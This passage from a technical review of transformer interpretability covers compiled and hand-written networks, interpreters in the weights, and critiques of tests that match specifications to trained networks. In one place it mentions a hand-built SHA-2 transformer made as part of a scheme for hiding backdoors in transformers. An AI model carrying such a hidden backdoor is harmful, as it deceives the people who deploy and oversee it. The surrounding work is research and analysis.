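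Rotating the residual stream would at least hide the variables from a tool that reads single coordinates. Compression would be more realistic still, but as the sorting example shows, it can leave us uncertain which algorithm the network runs, and the compiled network was useful because we knew. A possible compromise is to train an ordinary network to share the compiled one's causal structure. Compiled networks are also used to practice recovering programs from weights, as in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024). The TracrBench dataset (2024) collects RASP programs and their compiled weights for such uses.

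### Weights written by hand

Some people have written every weight by hand, usually to understand transformers better. In *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)*, Vogel builds a transformer that continues the sequence "aabaabaab…" by predicting "b" after two "a"s and "a" otherwise.

The network has one head and eight coordinates. Five encode the position, two encode the token and one holds the result. The QK part gives a score of 1,024 to the current position and the one before it, and 0 to the rest. The OV part turns "a" into +1 and "b" into −1 and writes the average to the result coordinate. The output map then turns an average of 1 (two "a"s) into "b" and an average of 0 (a mixed pair) into "a".

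On "aabaa" the averages are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Only the first is wrong. A single "a" has no predecessor to average with, so the head returns 1 and the network predicts "b", but the sequence continues with "a". The rule in words doesn't cover this case, but the weights still produce an output, and a trained network might produce a different one.

*Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* describes a much larger project, an attempt to make a transformer compute SHA-2, a standard cryptographic hash function, as part of a scheme for hiding backdoors in transformers. The author adapted an existing RASP version to Tracr's restrictions. SHA-2 works on blocks of 512 bits, but beyond about 400 tokens the compiled networks became so inaccurate that ones and zeros were indistinguishable. The post doesn't identify the cause. One possible cause is the dilution that also affects the depth counter, since a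 single token changes an average over 400 positions by only 1/400.

The author instead wrote the layers by hand, using named groups of coordinates as registers. Each position is represented by a point on a circle, and a head fetches the bit k places away by rotating the query k steps. Neighbouring points are so close that their scores differ by only about 2 parts in 100,000, so the key matrix has entries of 10¹⁰ so that the softmax can separate them. Erasing a register requires a separate layer, which reads the old value and adds its negative.

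Such details add up. The post builds an exclusive-or from simpler operations and needs 13 attention or MLP layers for it. A single MLP with two neurons could do it:

`a xor b = ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)`

Adding two 32-bit numbers always takes 32 rounds of carrying, because the network can't stop early when no carries are left. Each round takes 24 layers, so one addition uses nearly 800 layers. The construction is correct, but nobody would expect training to produce anything like it.

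Language models can now write weights too. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 descriptions of simple control tasks and asked for the weights of small networks, without any training or trial runs. On four of five tasks, these networks outperformed networks trained for 100,000 steps. Claude's networks weren't transformers, and all of them implemented textbook controllers. If language models come to write transformer weights routinely, researchers could compare a trained network with many candidate specifications instead of one, though the candidates would mostly be standard solutions if the models kept writing the kind Claude wrote here.

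### Normalization and limited precision

Tracr's transformers have no normalization, and they compute with enough precision for short strings. Real language models make both assumptions false.

Yang and colleagues sort their recipes by whether a ReLU network can carry them out exactly. Any Boolean function of a set of bits is exact, and so are the minimum and maximum of two numbers. A comparison such as "is x greater than 0?" isn't, because its result jumps from 0 to 1 and an MLP's output can't jump. It becomes exact only if the inputs stay away from the threshold, for instance because they are whole numbers. Whole numbers are a full unit apart, so the two-neuron step from the depth test works without the factor of 63 that magnified errors there:

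`[z ≥ θ] = ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)`

Yang and colleagues suggest using two coordinates for truth values that must survive normalization, (+1, −1) for false and (−1, +1) for true. Both pairs have the same mean and spread, so normalization affects them in the same way. A single coordinate set to 0 or 1 lacks this property.

Chawla and Dhiman (2026) point out in *LM2* that bfloat16, the number format of many language models, represents every whole number exactly only up to 256. The next one it can store is 258, so a coordinate that counts up in ones gets stuck at 256. They designed a small story generator around this limit so that, once trained, it could be compiled into the weights of a larger model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The small model's neurons output only 0 or 1, and its weights are small whole numbers, chosen so that no neuron's input sum can range over more than 511 units. One of the two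 ReLU forms of the step function then always stays within 256.

The compiled generator takes up 40 added layers and, in the tested runs, produced the same characters as a separate whole-number version. It predicts held-out text less well than an unconstrained small model (1.145 bits per character against 0.894), although the two models also differ in other ways. Because the network was designed to be compiled, the exact match is weak evidence about typical trained networks.

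*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) compiled arithmetic into two pretrained models without redesigning them. Sah notes that current models violate three of Tracr's assumptions: that the MLPs have biases, that position has fixed coordinates, and that the stream is not normalized. Normalization is the hardest to handle, because it rescales the stream by a factor that varies more than 250-fold from token to token. The MLPs in these models compute two linear projections of the stream, pass one through a smooth function, and multiply the results. Without biases, the output of such a layer shrinks at least as fast as the square of its input's scale, so no single layer can reliably return 1 for "true".

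Sah handles normalization by storing a reference value next to each variable. Normalization multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. McCann's depth test still works after normalization for the same reason, but it only needs the correct sign. Sah's circuits have to recover the actual value, which takes a sum over many neurons with different scales.

The trained stream also had no room for new variables, because its activity extended in every direction and clearing any of them would have lost information. Sah instead widened the stream by 1,140 coordinates in IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and 2,555 in Qwen 3.5 4B. The two models then solved 99.17% and 100% of 1,200 problems with six-digit numbers. Fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 examples reached 42.2% and 61.7%. These results show how well a known algorithm can work inside a language model, but not how the model did arithmetic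 before, because the new circuit was added beside the old weights and doesn't describe them.

### Interpreters in the weights

Other compilers put a general-purpose machine into the weights, so that the same network can run any program. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) represents the network's state as a table with 155 rows and 1,024 columns, which holds the memory, the program and a counter for the current instruction. One pass through eight layers executes one instruction, and the output becomes the next input. The first layer fetches the instruction, the second and third fetch its operands, the fourth subtracts, the fifth stores the result, and the sixth and seventh choose the next instruction. All 22 instructions share the same subtraction layer, because the earlier layers prepare the operands so that subtraction gives the right result.

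That layer handles 8-bit numbers without a chain of carries. For each output bit, it forms a weighted sum of the differences in that bit and all lower ones. The output bit depends only on which of four ranges the sum falls into, and three two-neuron steps can distinguish these ranges. Turkcan proved that this works and also checked all 65,536 pairs of inputs. The hand-written SHA network uses nearly 800 layers for an addition, largely because it stores one bit per position and has to move carries by attention. Loom avoids this by keeping all the bits of a number in one column, where an MLP can read them together.

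The eighth layer only corrects errors in the stored bits. Each bit should be exactly +1 or −1, but the softmax and rounding push the values slightly off, and the errors would build up over many passes. The layer resets any value within 0.1 of +1 or −1 to exactly +1 or −1, whichever is closer. Specifications on paper rarely include such a step because they assume exact numbers.

Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, took a different route and had a transformer execute C programs token by token. Turkcan describes the network as an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format, with seven layers and 36 coordinates. Each step of the computation becomes a new token, so reading from memory means attending to the right earlier token, possibly millions of steps back. According to austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, each head works in only two dimensions and places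 memory addresses on a parabola. If address a has the key (2a, −a²) and the query for address q is (q, 1), the score is

`2qa − a² = q² − (q − a)²`

which is highest exactly when a = q. Because the keys lie on a curve in a plane, a geometric search can find the best one without going through them all. The time per lookup then grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Describing the weights of these machines is not enough to explain how they solve a particular problem. A complete account of Loom's weights would describe the 22 instructions but not how the network solves a Sudoku, because the Sudoku-solving program is part of the input.

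### Parity, where constructions exist and training fails

Parity has at least two very different constructions. Chiang and Cholak published one in 2022 that needs only two layers. Suppose the input has n positions, including a start marker at position 0, and k of its tokens are ones. A head in the first layer averages over the string to get k/n. The MLP compares this with i/n at each position i, and writes the value 1/n at position k and zero elsewhere. In the second layer, one head attends more to even positions and another attends more to odd ones. If the first of these returns the larger value, k is even; otherwise, k is odd. For "1011", k is 3, so the nonzero value is at position 3 and the answer is odd.

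The construction is correct at every length, but its signal shrinks as the input gets longer. With n tokens, the mark has size 1/n, and the second average reduces it by roughly another factor of n, so at 100 tokens the two heads differ by about one part in 10,000.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, give a construction that keeps its signals at full strength but uses many more layers. ALTA is a language and compiler modelled on RASP and Tracr. It adds loops, which it implements by using the same weights in every layer, and it can compile to Universal Transformers, in which the number of layers depends on the input. Its parity program passes a running result from left to right. Each position starts with its own bit, and only the first counts as done. In every layer, a position that isn't done but whose left neighbour is takes the exclusive-or of the neighbour's result and its own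 bit, and is then done too. On "101" the values develop like this:

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 (done) | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1 (done) | 1 (done) | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1 (done) | 1 (done) | 0 (done) |

The last position ends with 0, so the number of ones is even. A string of N tokens takes N − 1 layers.

ALTA also describes MLPs more compactly than Tracr. Tracr's lookup tables have an entry for every combination of input values, while ALTA uses a list of rules and needs only one neuron per rule. Checking whether five letters form one of 1,000 known words would take a full table of 26⁵ entries, or almost 12 million, but only 1,000 rules. This makes larger programs practical. Shaw and colleagues wrote one that adds numbers of any length and another that solves SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into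 sequences of actions.

The failed runs by Altabaa and colleagues showed that neither parity construction predicts what training does. Shaw and colleagues investigated why training misses an algorithm that the network can represent. Correct final answers alone may give too little guidance, so they also trained networks on the intermediate values that the ALTA program produces at each step. This was sometimes enough for the network to learn the algorithm, but in other cases the network still failed, for example because the type of positional encoding didn't suit the algorithm.

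Another possibility is that the training data don't determine the algorithm. Shaw and colleagues call a program minimal for a training set if removing any part of it would change some prediction on that set. They prove that if a program isn't minimal, the compiled network has weights that one can change freely without affecting any training prediction, even when training also supervises the intermediate steps. For example, the parity program needs an entry for each position, so if no training string has more than 40 tokens, the data don't constrain the entries from the 41st onwards. The bracket network's loss of depth accuracy on longer strings may have a similar cause.

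## Testing outputs and the effects of interventions

Training may not find an algorithm that a transformer can represent, so a specification needs to be tested against the trained network. McCann chose four such tests for the bracket network and set a threshold for each before the analysis.

| Compared | Measure | Threshold | Mismatch the test should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | average KL divergence over 10 million samples | below 10⁻⁴ | the specification and the network give different answers |
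| Weights | largest mean squared error, after allowing for changes that leave the function as it was | below 10⁻³ | the answers agree but the weights don't |
| Patch effects | correlation between predicted and measured changes in output after fixing one connection at its average | above 0.99 | the network reaches the same answers by other internal routes |
| Ablation losses | correlation between predicted and measured increases in loss after fixing one component at its average | above 0.99 | the routes agree, but the network depends on them more or less than predicted, for instance because it has a backup |

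A researcher who sets thresholds before seeing the results can't quietly weaken a claim afterward. McCann set four thresholds in advance and reports that the network narrowly missed the first. It passed the other three, but McCann acknowledges that it could not have failed them.

### What the output score measures

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the specification gives answer k the probability p_k and the network gives it q_k, then

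`KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k · log(p_k / q_k)`

The divergence is 0 if the specification and the network give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the network gives less probability to answers that have high probability under the specification. For example, a specification that gives depths 1 and 2 a probability of 50% each has a divergence of 0.51 from a network that gives them 90% and 10%.

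McCann compares the network with the correct answers, which never split. The right answer has probability 1 and everything else has 0, so only one term of the sum is left:

`KL(p ‖ q) = 1 · log(1 / q_right) = −log q_right`

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss that training minimizes. It measures how confidently the network gives the right answer and doesn't depend on how the specification reaches that answer. A program that averages brackets, one that crosses off matching pairs, and a table listing the answer for every string would all get the same score on the same network.

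The bracket network's loss was 1.74 × 10⁻⁴, the average of 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ for the bracket type, 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ for validity and 3.63 × 10⁻⁴ for depth. A network that gave the correct depth 99.96% of the probability at every position would have the same depth loss. The bracket network's depth loss is probably concentrated at a few positions where it splits the probability between neighbouring depths.

The score also depends on how the network was trained. McCann had planned to use an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, but replaced it with weight decay, which also keeps weights small, because the L1 penalty would have held the loss at about 10⁻³, ten times the threshold. A network trained with the L1 penalty would have failed the test even if it ran the same algorithm. Comparing the network with the derived specification wouldn't help, since that score is 0 by construction.

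To show that the test can detect a bad match, McCann built a decoy, a copy of the network with a damaged depth output. In the decoy, depths 0 and 1 share the average of their two rows in the output map, as do depths 2 and 3, and so on. The two depths in a pair always get the same score, so the decoy can at best give each of them half of the probability. Its loss on depth is then log 2, or 0.693. The other two outputs are intact and add almost nothing, so the average over all three is 0.693/3 = 0.231. McCann measured 0.226. (Nine depths leave one without a partner, which may explain the small difference.)

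This is almost a thousand times the intact network's score, but the decoy is easy to detect. It has to guess between two depths at nearly every position, so counting wrong answers would be enough. The decoy also changes the network, not the specification, so it doesn't show whether the test can distinguish right from wrong explanations of the same network.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid. The tests used ten systems with known explanations, including a Tracr transformer and a simulated processor, along with explanations that the researchers had deliberately broken. Measures based only on outputs, including KL divergence, did not reliably distinguish the correct explanations from the broken ones.

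Outputs are a better test of a specification if it predicts more than the right answers. A version of the depth line with soft steps would predict how the network divides its probability among the possible outputs. It would also predict a more even split late in the string, where the averages for neighbouring depths are closer together. McCann breaks the loss down by output but not by position, so readers can't check the prediction about late positions from the published numbers.

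Unusual inputs are useful for the same reason. A better depth formula would have predicted that the network loses accuracy on longer strings, and which depths it gets wrong there. Another test would be to put a padding token in the middle of a string. The printed program would add 0 to the balance and continue, and the test would show whether the network does the same.

Averages over ordinary inputs can also hide rare failures. Méloux and colleagues compiled programs that rank the tokens in a string, and tested an incorrect explanation that fails only when the smallest token comes first. In a string of ℓ different tokens, this happens one time in ℓ. The number of interventions needed to detect the error grew in proportion to ℓ. In general, an error on a fraction p of inputs takes on the order of 1/p tries to find, regardless of the network's size. McCann's printed family rule goes wrong within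 three brackets on about 4% of random strings, so testing 75 random strings would have revealed the error with about 95% probability.

### Predicting the effect of an ablation

The value of McCann's patching and ablation tests depends on where the prediction comes from.

McCann first planned to use attribution patching, a shortcut that estimates the effect from the slope of the loss. If a is a component's normal output, ā its average and L the loss, then

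`predicted effect = ∇L(a) · (ā − a)`

The gradient ∇L(a) is the rate at which the loss changes as the component's output moves away from a. One backward pass gives this gradient for every component, so the method takes little compute. But the method failed on the bracket network. McCann trained the network five times from different seeds, the random numbers that set a run's starting weights and data order. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59.

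McCann attributes the failure to convergence. Once a network assigns almost all of the probability to the right answers, small changes barely affect its loss. For example, if the loss is L(a) = (a − 3)², where a is normally 3 and has an average of 1, the slope at 3 is 0. Attribution patching therefore predicts that replacing a with its average will have no effect, but this ablation raises the loss by 4. When the slope is close to zero, noise can even determine the sign of the prediction.

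McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which adds up the slope along the whole way from a to ā:

`predicted effect = ∫₀¹ ∇L(a + s(ā − a)) · (ā − a) ds`

In the example, the slope goes steadily from 0 to −4, so it averages −2. Multiplying by the distance, also −2, gives the correct answer, 4.

The method's formula does not include the specification. It always gives the correct answer, because integrating the slope of L from a to ā gives L(ā) − L(a), which is exactly what the ablation measures. McCann's correlations of 0.9996 for patching and 0.9997 for ablation therefore compare a quantity with itself. They are slightly below 1 because the computer approximates the integral with a sum of 32 steps.

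Comparing the two methods is still useful by itself. On one checkpoint of Pythia-70m, a small language model, attribution patching reached a correlation of 0.05 and integrated gradients reached 0.98. A language model rarely gives any next word a probability close to 1, so a flat loss probably doesn't fully explain the low correlation. McCann ablated entire layers, and the slope at a single point is a poor guide to the effect of such a large change.

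The tests can fail when the prediction comes from a different network. Four networks trained from later seeds shared the first network's embedding and output maps. McCann matched their components to the first network's and used the effects measured in the first network to predict theirs. The correlations were 0.69, 0.54, 0.63 and 0.52, far below the threshold. McCann used only one kind of intervention, so patching and ablation are the same measurement here. On outputs, three of the four networks passed and the fourth missed the threshold by less than a factor of two. Networks can therefore agree closely in their outputs and still depend on their components to different degrees.

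The implications of this failure for the printed program are less clear. Two networks could both run the program but differ in how much backup they have for the depth counter. The matching could also have paired the wrong heads.

Correlation is also a crude measure for this purpose. With only ten components (eight heads and two MLPs), a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to differ from zero at the 5% level. A single component with a very large effect, such as the depth counter, can dominate the result. Correlation also ignores scale, so the score would still be 1 if every prediction were ten times too small, although McCann's stated aim is to check whether the output changes by the predicted amount.

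### Swapping values between runs

A test of the printed program has to get its predictions from running that program, and interchange interventions make this possible. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses the definition introduced by Atticus Geiger and others. The tester runs the network on a base input but replaces an internal value with the value it has on a second input, the source, then makes the same replacement in the program. If the program describes the network, both give the same output.

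The depth counter is a good example of what this adds to a comparison of outputs. According to the specification, the head writes the average balance so far, and the MLP scales it up by the number of positions. Suppose a rival account claims that the head writes the depth itself. Both accounts give the correct depth for `([])` at every position. Now take the head's output at the first bracket of `(`, which is 1 on either account, and copy it into the run on `([])` at the fourth bracket. (The example leaves out the start marker.)

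| Account of the head | Depth at the fourth bracket before the swap | Depth after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| writes the average | 0 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| writes the depth | 0 | 1 |

The swap keeps the head's output within its normal range, since an average of 1 at the fourth bracket also occurs in `((((`. The secondary head has a weaker copy of the depth signal, which keeps its old value if only the main head's output changes. The specification therefore has to state which parts to swap together.

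A similar swap could show part of what the printed validity rule is missing. The average at the second bracket of `))` is −1. Suppose someone copies that value into the second position of `()`. Under the printed program, the validity flag should stay at 0, because the program's validity lines don't use the depth. If the network detects surplus closers by checking for a negative balance, the flag should switch to 1.

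When all such interventions agree, the program is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that some map τ translates the network's internal states into values of the program's variables, and that intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching intervention in the program. In practice, researchers sample pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the program predicts. Lu and colleagues reported this kind of score for adding one to a binary number.

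An explanation with a perfect score can still contain errors. Méloux and colleagues ran six experiments with broken explanations that either fit all ordinary behaviour or fail only under particular interventions. Interchange intervention accuracy detected the errors in two of the six. It checks only the final output, so it can overlook errors in the intermediate variables, and it never intervenes on parts of the network that the explanation omits.

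They propose a measure, the causal abstraction error, that detected all six. It intervenes on several variables at once and adds noise to the parts the explanation doesn't mention. If the explanation is complete, this noise should make no difference. Without the noise, the measure missed two. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough.

In the bracket network, ACDC kept a head in layer 1 that has no role in the printed program. If swapping that head's output changes the network's answers, the program is incomplete. The fact that ACDC kept the head suggests that the swap would change them.

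### Networks trained to fit a specification

Gupta and colleagues ran into the problem of unmentioned parts when they tried to train networks to implement known algorithms. They started from interchange intervention training, a method by Geiger and others. This method makes the same swaps in a program and a network during training, and penalizes the network when their outputs differ.

Suppose the program computes 3x and then adds 2. The network adds up three parts, and only the first of them corresponds to the program's 3x:

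```
A = 3x
B = x + 2
C = -x
```

The sum is 3x + 2, as it should be. In a run with x = 1, replacing A with its value for x = 4 gives 12 + 3 − 1 = 14, as the program predicts. Every swap of A matches the program's prediction, so the network passes. But B and C also depend on x, and the program doesn't account for what they do. Replacing only B with its value for x = 4 gives 3 + 6 − 1 = 8, although the correct answer for x = 1 is 5.

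Gupta and colleagues' stricter version also swaps the unmatched parts and penalizes any change in the output. They used it to train 86 small transformers, 85 on programs compiled with Tracr and one on a simplified circuit from the language model GPT-2. Each network's algorithm is known, as in a compiled network, but in the example the paper shows, the weights are distributed much like those of a normally trained network.

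This makes it possible to check tools that search for circuits. On 16 of the networks, ACDC found the true circuit significantly more often than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts. An earlier comparison on fewer tasks had found no clear difference between the two. Attribution patching did poorly, but a version with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap succeeded. This agrees with McCann's experience with the bracket network.

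There is some doubt about how well anyone knows these circuits. The training matches whole heads and MLPs to the program, so it doesn't determine how a head encodes its value. The outputs changed when Gupta and colleagues set components outside the circuit to zero, but not when they replaced the same components with their averages. They suggest from the zeroing result that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

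### Comparing two networks without a specification

The low correlations McCann found between seeds leave open whether the five bracket networks run the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to answer such questions without first identifying the algorithm.

In one test of whether two networks share an algorithm, researchers make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task. They check whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Representations are close if a linear map converts one set into the other with little error. If the networks share an algorithm, neither should be consistently closer, and the score, called congruity, is near 1. If a network is always closer to its own variants, the score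 is 0.

To calibrate the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six transformers in RASP that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. They used a technique from Gupta and colleagues to produce 100 variants of each. Variants of the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The method also separated GPT-2 models from Pythia models on a task for which other researchers had found different circuits in the two families. Congruity was 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

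The RASP calibration is probably easier than the real problem. Training a variant to keep a program's internal values also tends to make its representations similar, while two independently trained networks may encode the same values in less similar ways. Méloux and colleagues also found that similar representations alone don't reliably identify a valid explanation. High congruity among the bracket networks would suggest a common algorithm, but identifying it would require interventions.

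### When the mapping does the work

An interchange intervention requires knowing where the network stores each of the program's variables. A value such as the depth is usually spread over many coordinates, so researchers train an alignment map that converts the network's hidden state into new coordinates, swap some of these, and convert the result back. The usual method, distributed alignment search, uses a rotation as the map and trains it until the swaps have the effects the program predicts.

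This raises the worry that the map itself might perform the program's computation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, one can match any algorithm for a task to almost any network that solves it. Their main assumptions are that every layer retains enough information to identify the input, that every layer can still lead to any output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

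Roughly, the theorem holds because a hidden state that identifies the input also determines the value of every variable in every program. The map can therefore compute each value and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map can return a hidden state that produces the output the program predicts. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network contributes little beyond its input and output.

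Their experiments used sentences like "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to", which should continue with "Anna". The program had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, the swaps agreed with the program 100% of the time even in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

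Flexible maps also hid where a network computes something. On a task about whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, with rotations, the third layer of a small network matched the program much less well than the earlier layers did, but with a flexible map, all layers matched almost perfectly.

The same work partly answers the objection. The flexible map no longer worked when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. This suggests that the map had memorized much of what it needed, and that testing maps on new kinds of input would catch some spurious matches.

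*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), by Geiger, Harding and Icard, builds on this point. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system does in new situations. For example, if a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, and we explain this by an internal variable for "the second pair is the same", we should expect the child to make the same judgement with arrows. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this, because it has no connection to how the child would process an arrow.

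They also see this as a partial argument for linear maps, because if a value can be read linearly, later layers can plausibly read it that way too. They don't treat it as a general rule, since small recurrent networks are known to store some sequences non-linearly.

Another safeguard is to try the same procedure on a deliberately wrong program, as Lu and colleagues did. A procedure flexible enough to fit anything would match that program too.

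Linear maps can also mislead by joining two directions that the network doesn't connect. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which one direction separates the inputs by some property and the other changes the output. A swap that moves the hidden state along both makes the property appear to cause the output. The paper demonstrates this in the language model Pythia-1b with a deliberately absurd rule that the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural.

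Sutter, Yao and colleagues found the same problem with a more plausible variable, the carry in two-digit additions such as 27 + 64. Rotations alone could not locate the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger language model. A rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates did locate it, and swaps then shifted the answer by ten, as the program predicts. But when they removed those two dimensions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1% on average, so the pair they found may matter slightly, but the model hardly needs it to add. They caution that other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model makes little use of the pair.

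A hand-written specification can restrict the map much more. All layers of the bracket network share one residual stream, so a single rotation would have to put every variable in its specified place at every layer. A rotation of 64 coordinates has 2,016 free parameters, far fewer than the number of weights in the two layers. A researcher could fit the rotation on some strings and test it on others. Distributed alignment search allows a separate map for each layer, which makes an accidental match easier.

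## Comparing weights when many weight settings compute the same function

When a specification sets every weight, the most direct comparison is to subtract its weights from those of the trained network. But two networks can have very different weights and still compute exactly the same function. A change to the weights that leaves the function unchanged is called a weight symmetry, and a fair comparison requires undoing such changes first.

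### The symmetries of the bracket network

The bracket network has no biases, and folding has moved its learned normalization factors into the neighbouring matrices. That leaves five kinds of symmetry.

| Change | Effect on the weights | Why the outputs stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering heads | two heads in a layer trade places | the layer adds up its heads' outputs |
| Changing coordinates within a head | W_Q becomes M·W_Q and W_K becomes M⁻ᵀ·W_K; W_V becomes N·W_V and W_O becomes W_O·N⁻¹ | M and N cancel in the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O·W_V, and the head depends only on these |
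| Reordering neurons | two neurons in an MLP trade places | the MLP adds up its neurons' outputs |
| Rescaling a neuron | input weights times c, output weights divided by c, for any positive c | ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) |
| Rotating the residual stream | every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream rotates with it | rotations preserve lengths and dot products |

McCann allows only rotations for M and N, but any invertible matrix works, as Li and Shen (2026) point out in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. For example, doubling W_Q and halving W_K leaves every attention score unchanged. No rotation can undo this change, so McCann's comparison would count it as an error. Weight decay probably limits the problem because it favours pairs of matrices of similar size.

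The rotation of the residual stream is the least obvious symmetry, but a stream with two coordinates is enough to show how it works. Suppose the stream is x = (1, 7), and a neuron has the input weights w = (2, 1) and the output weights u = (1, 0). The root-mean-square size of x is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so the neuron receives (0.2, 1.4). Its activation is 2 · 0.2 + 1 · 1.4 = 1.8, and it adds 1.8 times u to the stream. Now rotate everything with

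```
R = [ 0.6  -0.8 ]
    [ 0.8   0.6 ]
```

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | (1, 7) | (−5, 5) |
| After normalization | (0.2, 1.4) | (−1, 1) |
| Input weights | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Activation | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Output weights | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| New stream | (2.8, 7) | (−3.92, 6.44) |

The activation is the same, and the new stream on the right is the rotated version of the one on the left. The next layer therefore also starts with a rotated stream, and the argument repeats up to the output. It holds for any rotation because RᵀR is the identity, so (Rw)·(Rx) = wᵀRᵀRx = w·x, and the length of x doesn't change either. The normalization's factors must be folded into the weights first, because if it still multiplied the two coordinates by different factors, rotating before that step would give a different result from rotating after it.

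The mean squared error between the two sets of input weights is (1.6² + 1.2²)/2 = 2. McCann's threshold for a match is 0.001, so these two neurons would fail by a factor of 2,000 even though they compute the same function.

### Searching for the best alignment

To compare two trained networks, a researcher looks for the combination of symmetries that brings their weights as close together as possible. Trying every combination is hopeless, since 256 neurons alone have about 10⁵⁰⁷ possible orders. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, break the problem into steps that have efficient solutions:

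1. Find the rotation of the stream that best aligns all the matrices that read from it or write to it.
2. Compare each head in one network with each head in the other, and pair them so that the total difference is smallest. The comparison uses the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O·W_V, which don't depend on the coordinates inside a head.
3. Pair up the neurons by their input and output weights.

Each step depends on the others, so the search can repeat them. It may still end at an alignment that no single step can improve but that isn't the best overall.

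McCann compared the first bracket network, seed 0, with the four that shared its embedding and output maps. The search started from 16 random head orders, each with and without a rotation of the stream, and made six passes from each start. McCann then refined the rotation by gradient descent, writing it as R = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ with Aᵀ = −A. Any such A gives a rotation, so the optimizer can change A freely. The table shows the error of the worst-matching weight matrix.

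| Compared with seed 0 | Divergence between outputs | Weight error after search | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Seed 2 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Seed 3 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Seed 4 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.49 | 0.26 |

The outputs nearly agree, but the best weight error is more than 260 times the threshold. The largest errors are in the second layer's MLP. The two unused heads in that layer also contribute, because training does not push their weights towards any particular values. No symmetry in the table removes the error from these heads, since it comes from arbitrary weights that later layers do not use.

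The size of the weight error is hard to interpret. McCann's decoy, whose depth output is damaged, has a weight error of 0.357 from the intact network, seed 0. Before the refinement, the decoy was closer to seed 0 than any of the four working networks was.

McCann concludes that the remaining error is a real structural disagreement rather than the result of a poor search, partly because all 32 starts ended in the same narrow range. But the refinement then halved the error, so all 32 had stopped far from the best alignment. The search also aligned seed 0 with itself almost perfectly, but that is informative only if McCann first scrambled the copy with random symmetries, and McCann doesn't mention doing so.

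A further experiment is even less convincing. McCann searched for a rotation that would reduce the errors in weights and activations together, by minimizing

`(1 − λ) · weight error + λ · activation error`

Every λ above 0 gave a larger weight error and a larger activation error than λ = 0 did. McCann takes this to mean that the best rotation for weights is incompatible with the best one for activations. But when λ is between 0 and 1, a rotation that makes both errors larger can't minimize this sum, so the optimizer must have failed to find the minimum. For the two largest values, 10 and 100, 1 − λ is negative, so a larger weight error lowers the sum in the formula as printed.

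### Averaging aligned networks

Another way to judge an alignment is to average the two networks' weights and see whether the averaged network still works. Researchers measure the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The highest rise above the losses at the two ends is called the barrier. Without alignment, the barrier is usually large because the average mixes unrelated heads and neurons.

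Theus and colleagues also tried using gradient descent to adjust the alignment and lower the averaged network's loss. The transformed network still computes exactly what it did before, so the procedure can't lower the loss by retraining it. Li and Shen extended this to larger language models and let both networks' transformations change.

| Networks | No alignment | Matching weights | Alignment learned from the loss |
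|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformers on CIFAR-10 (Theus and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2-style models (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Pythia-160M (Li and Shen) | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B (Li and Shen) | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

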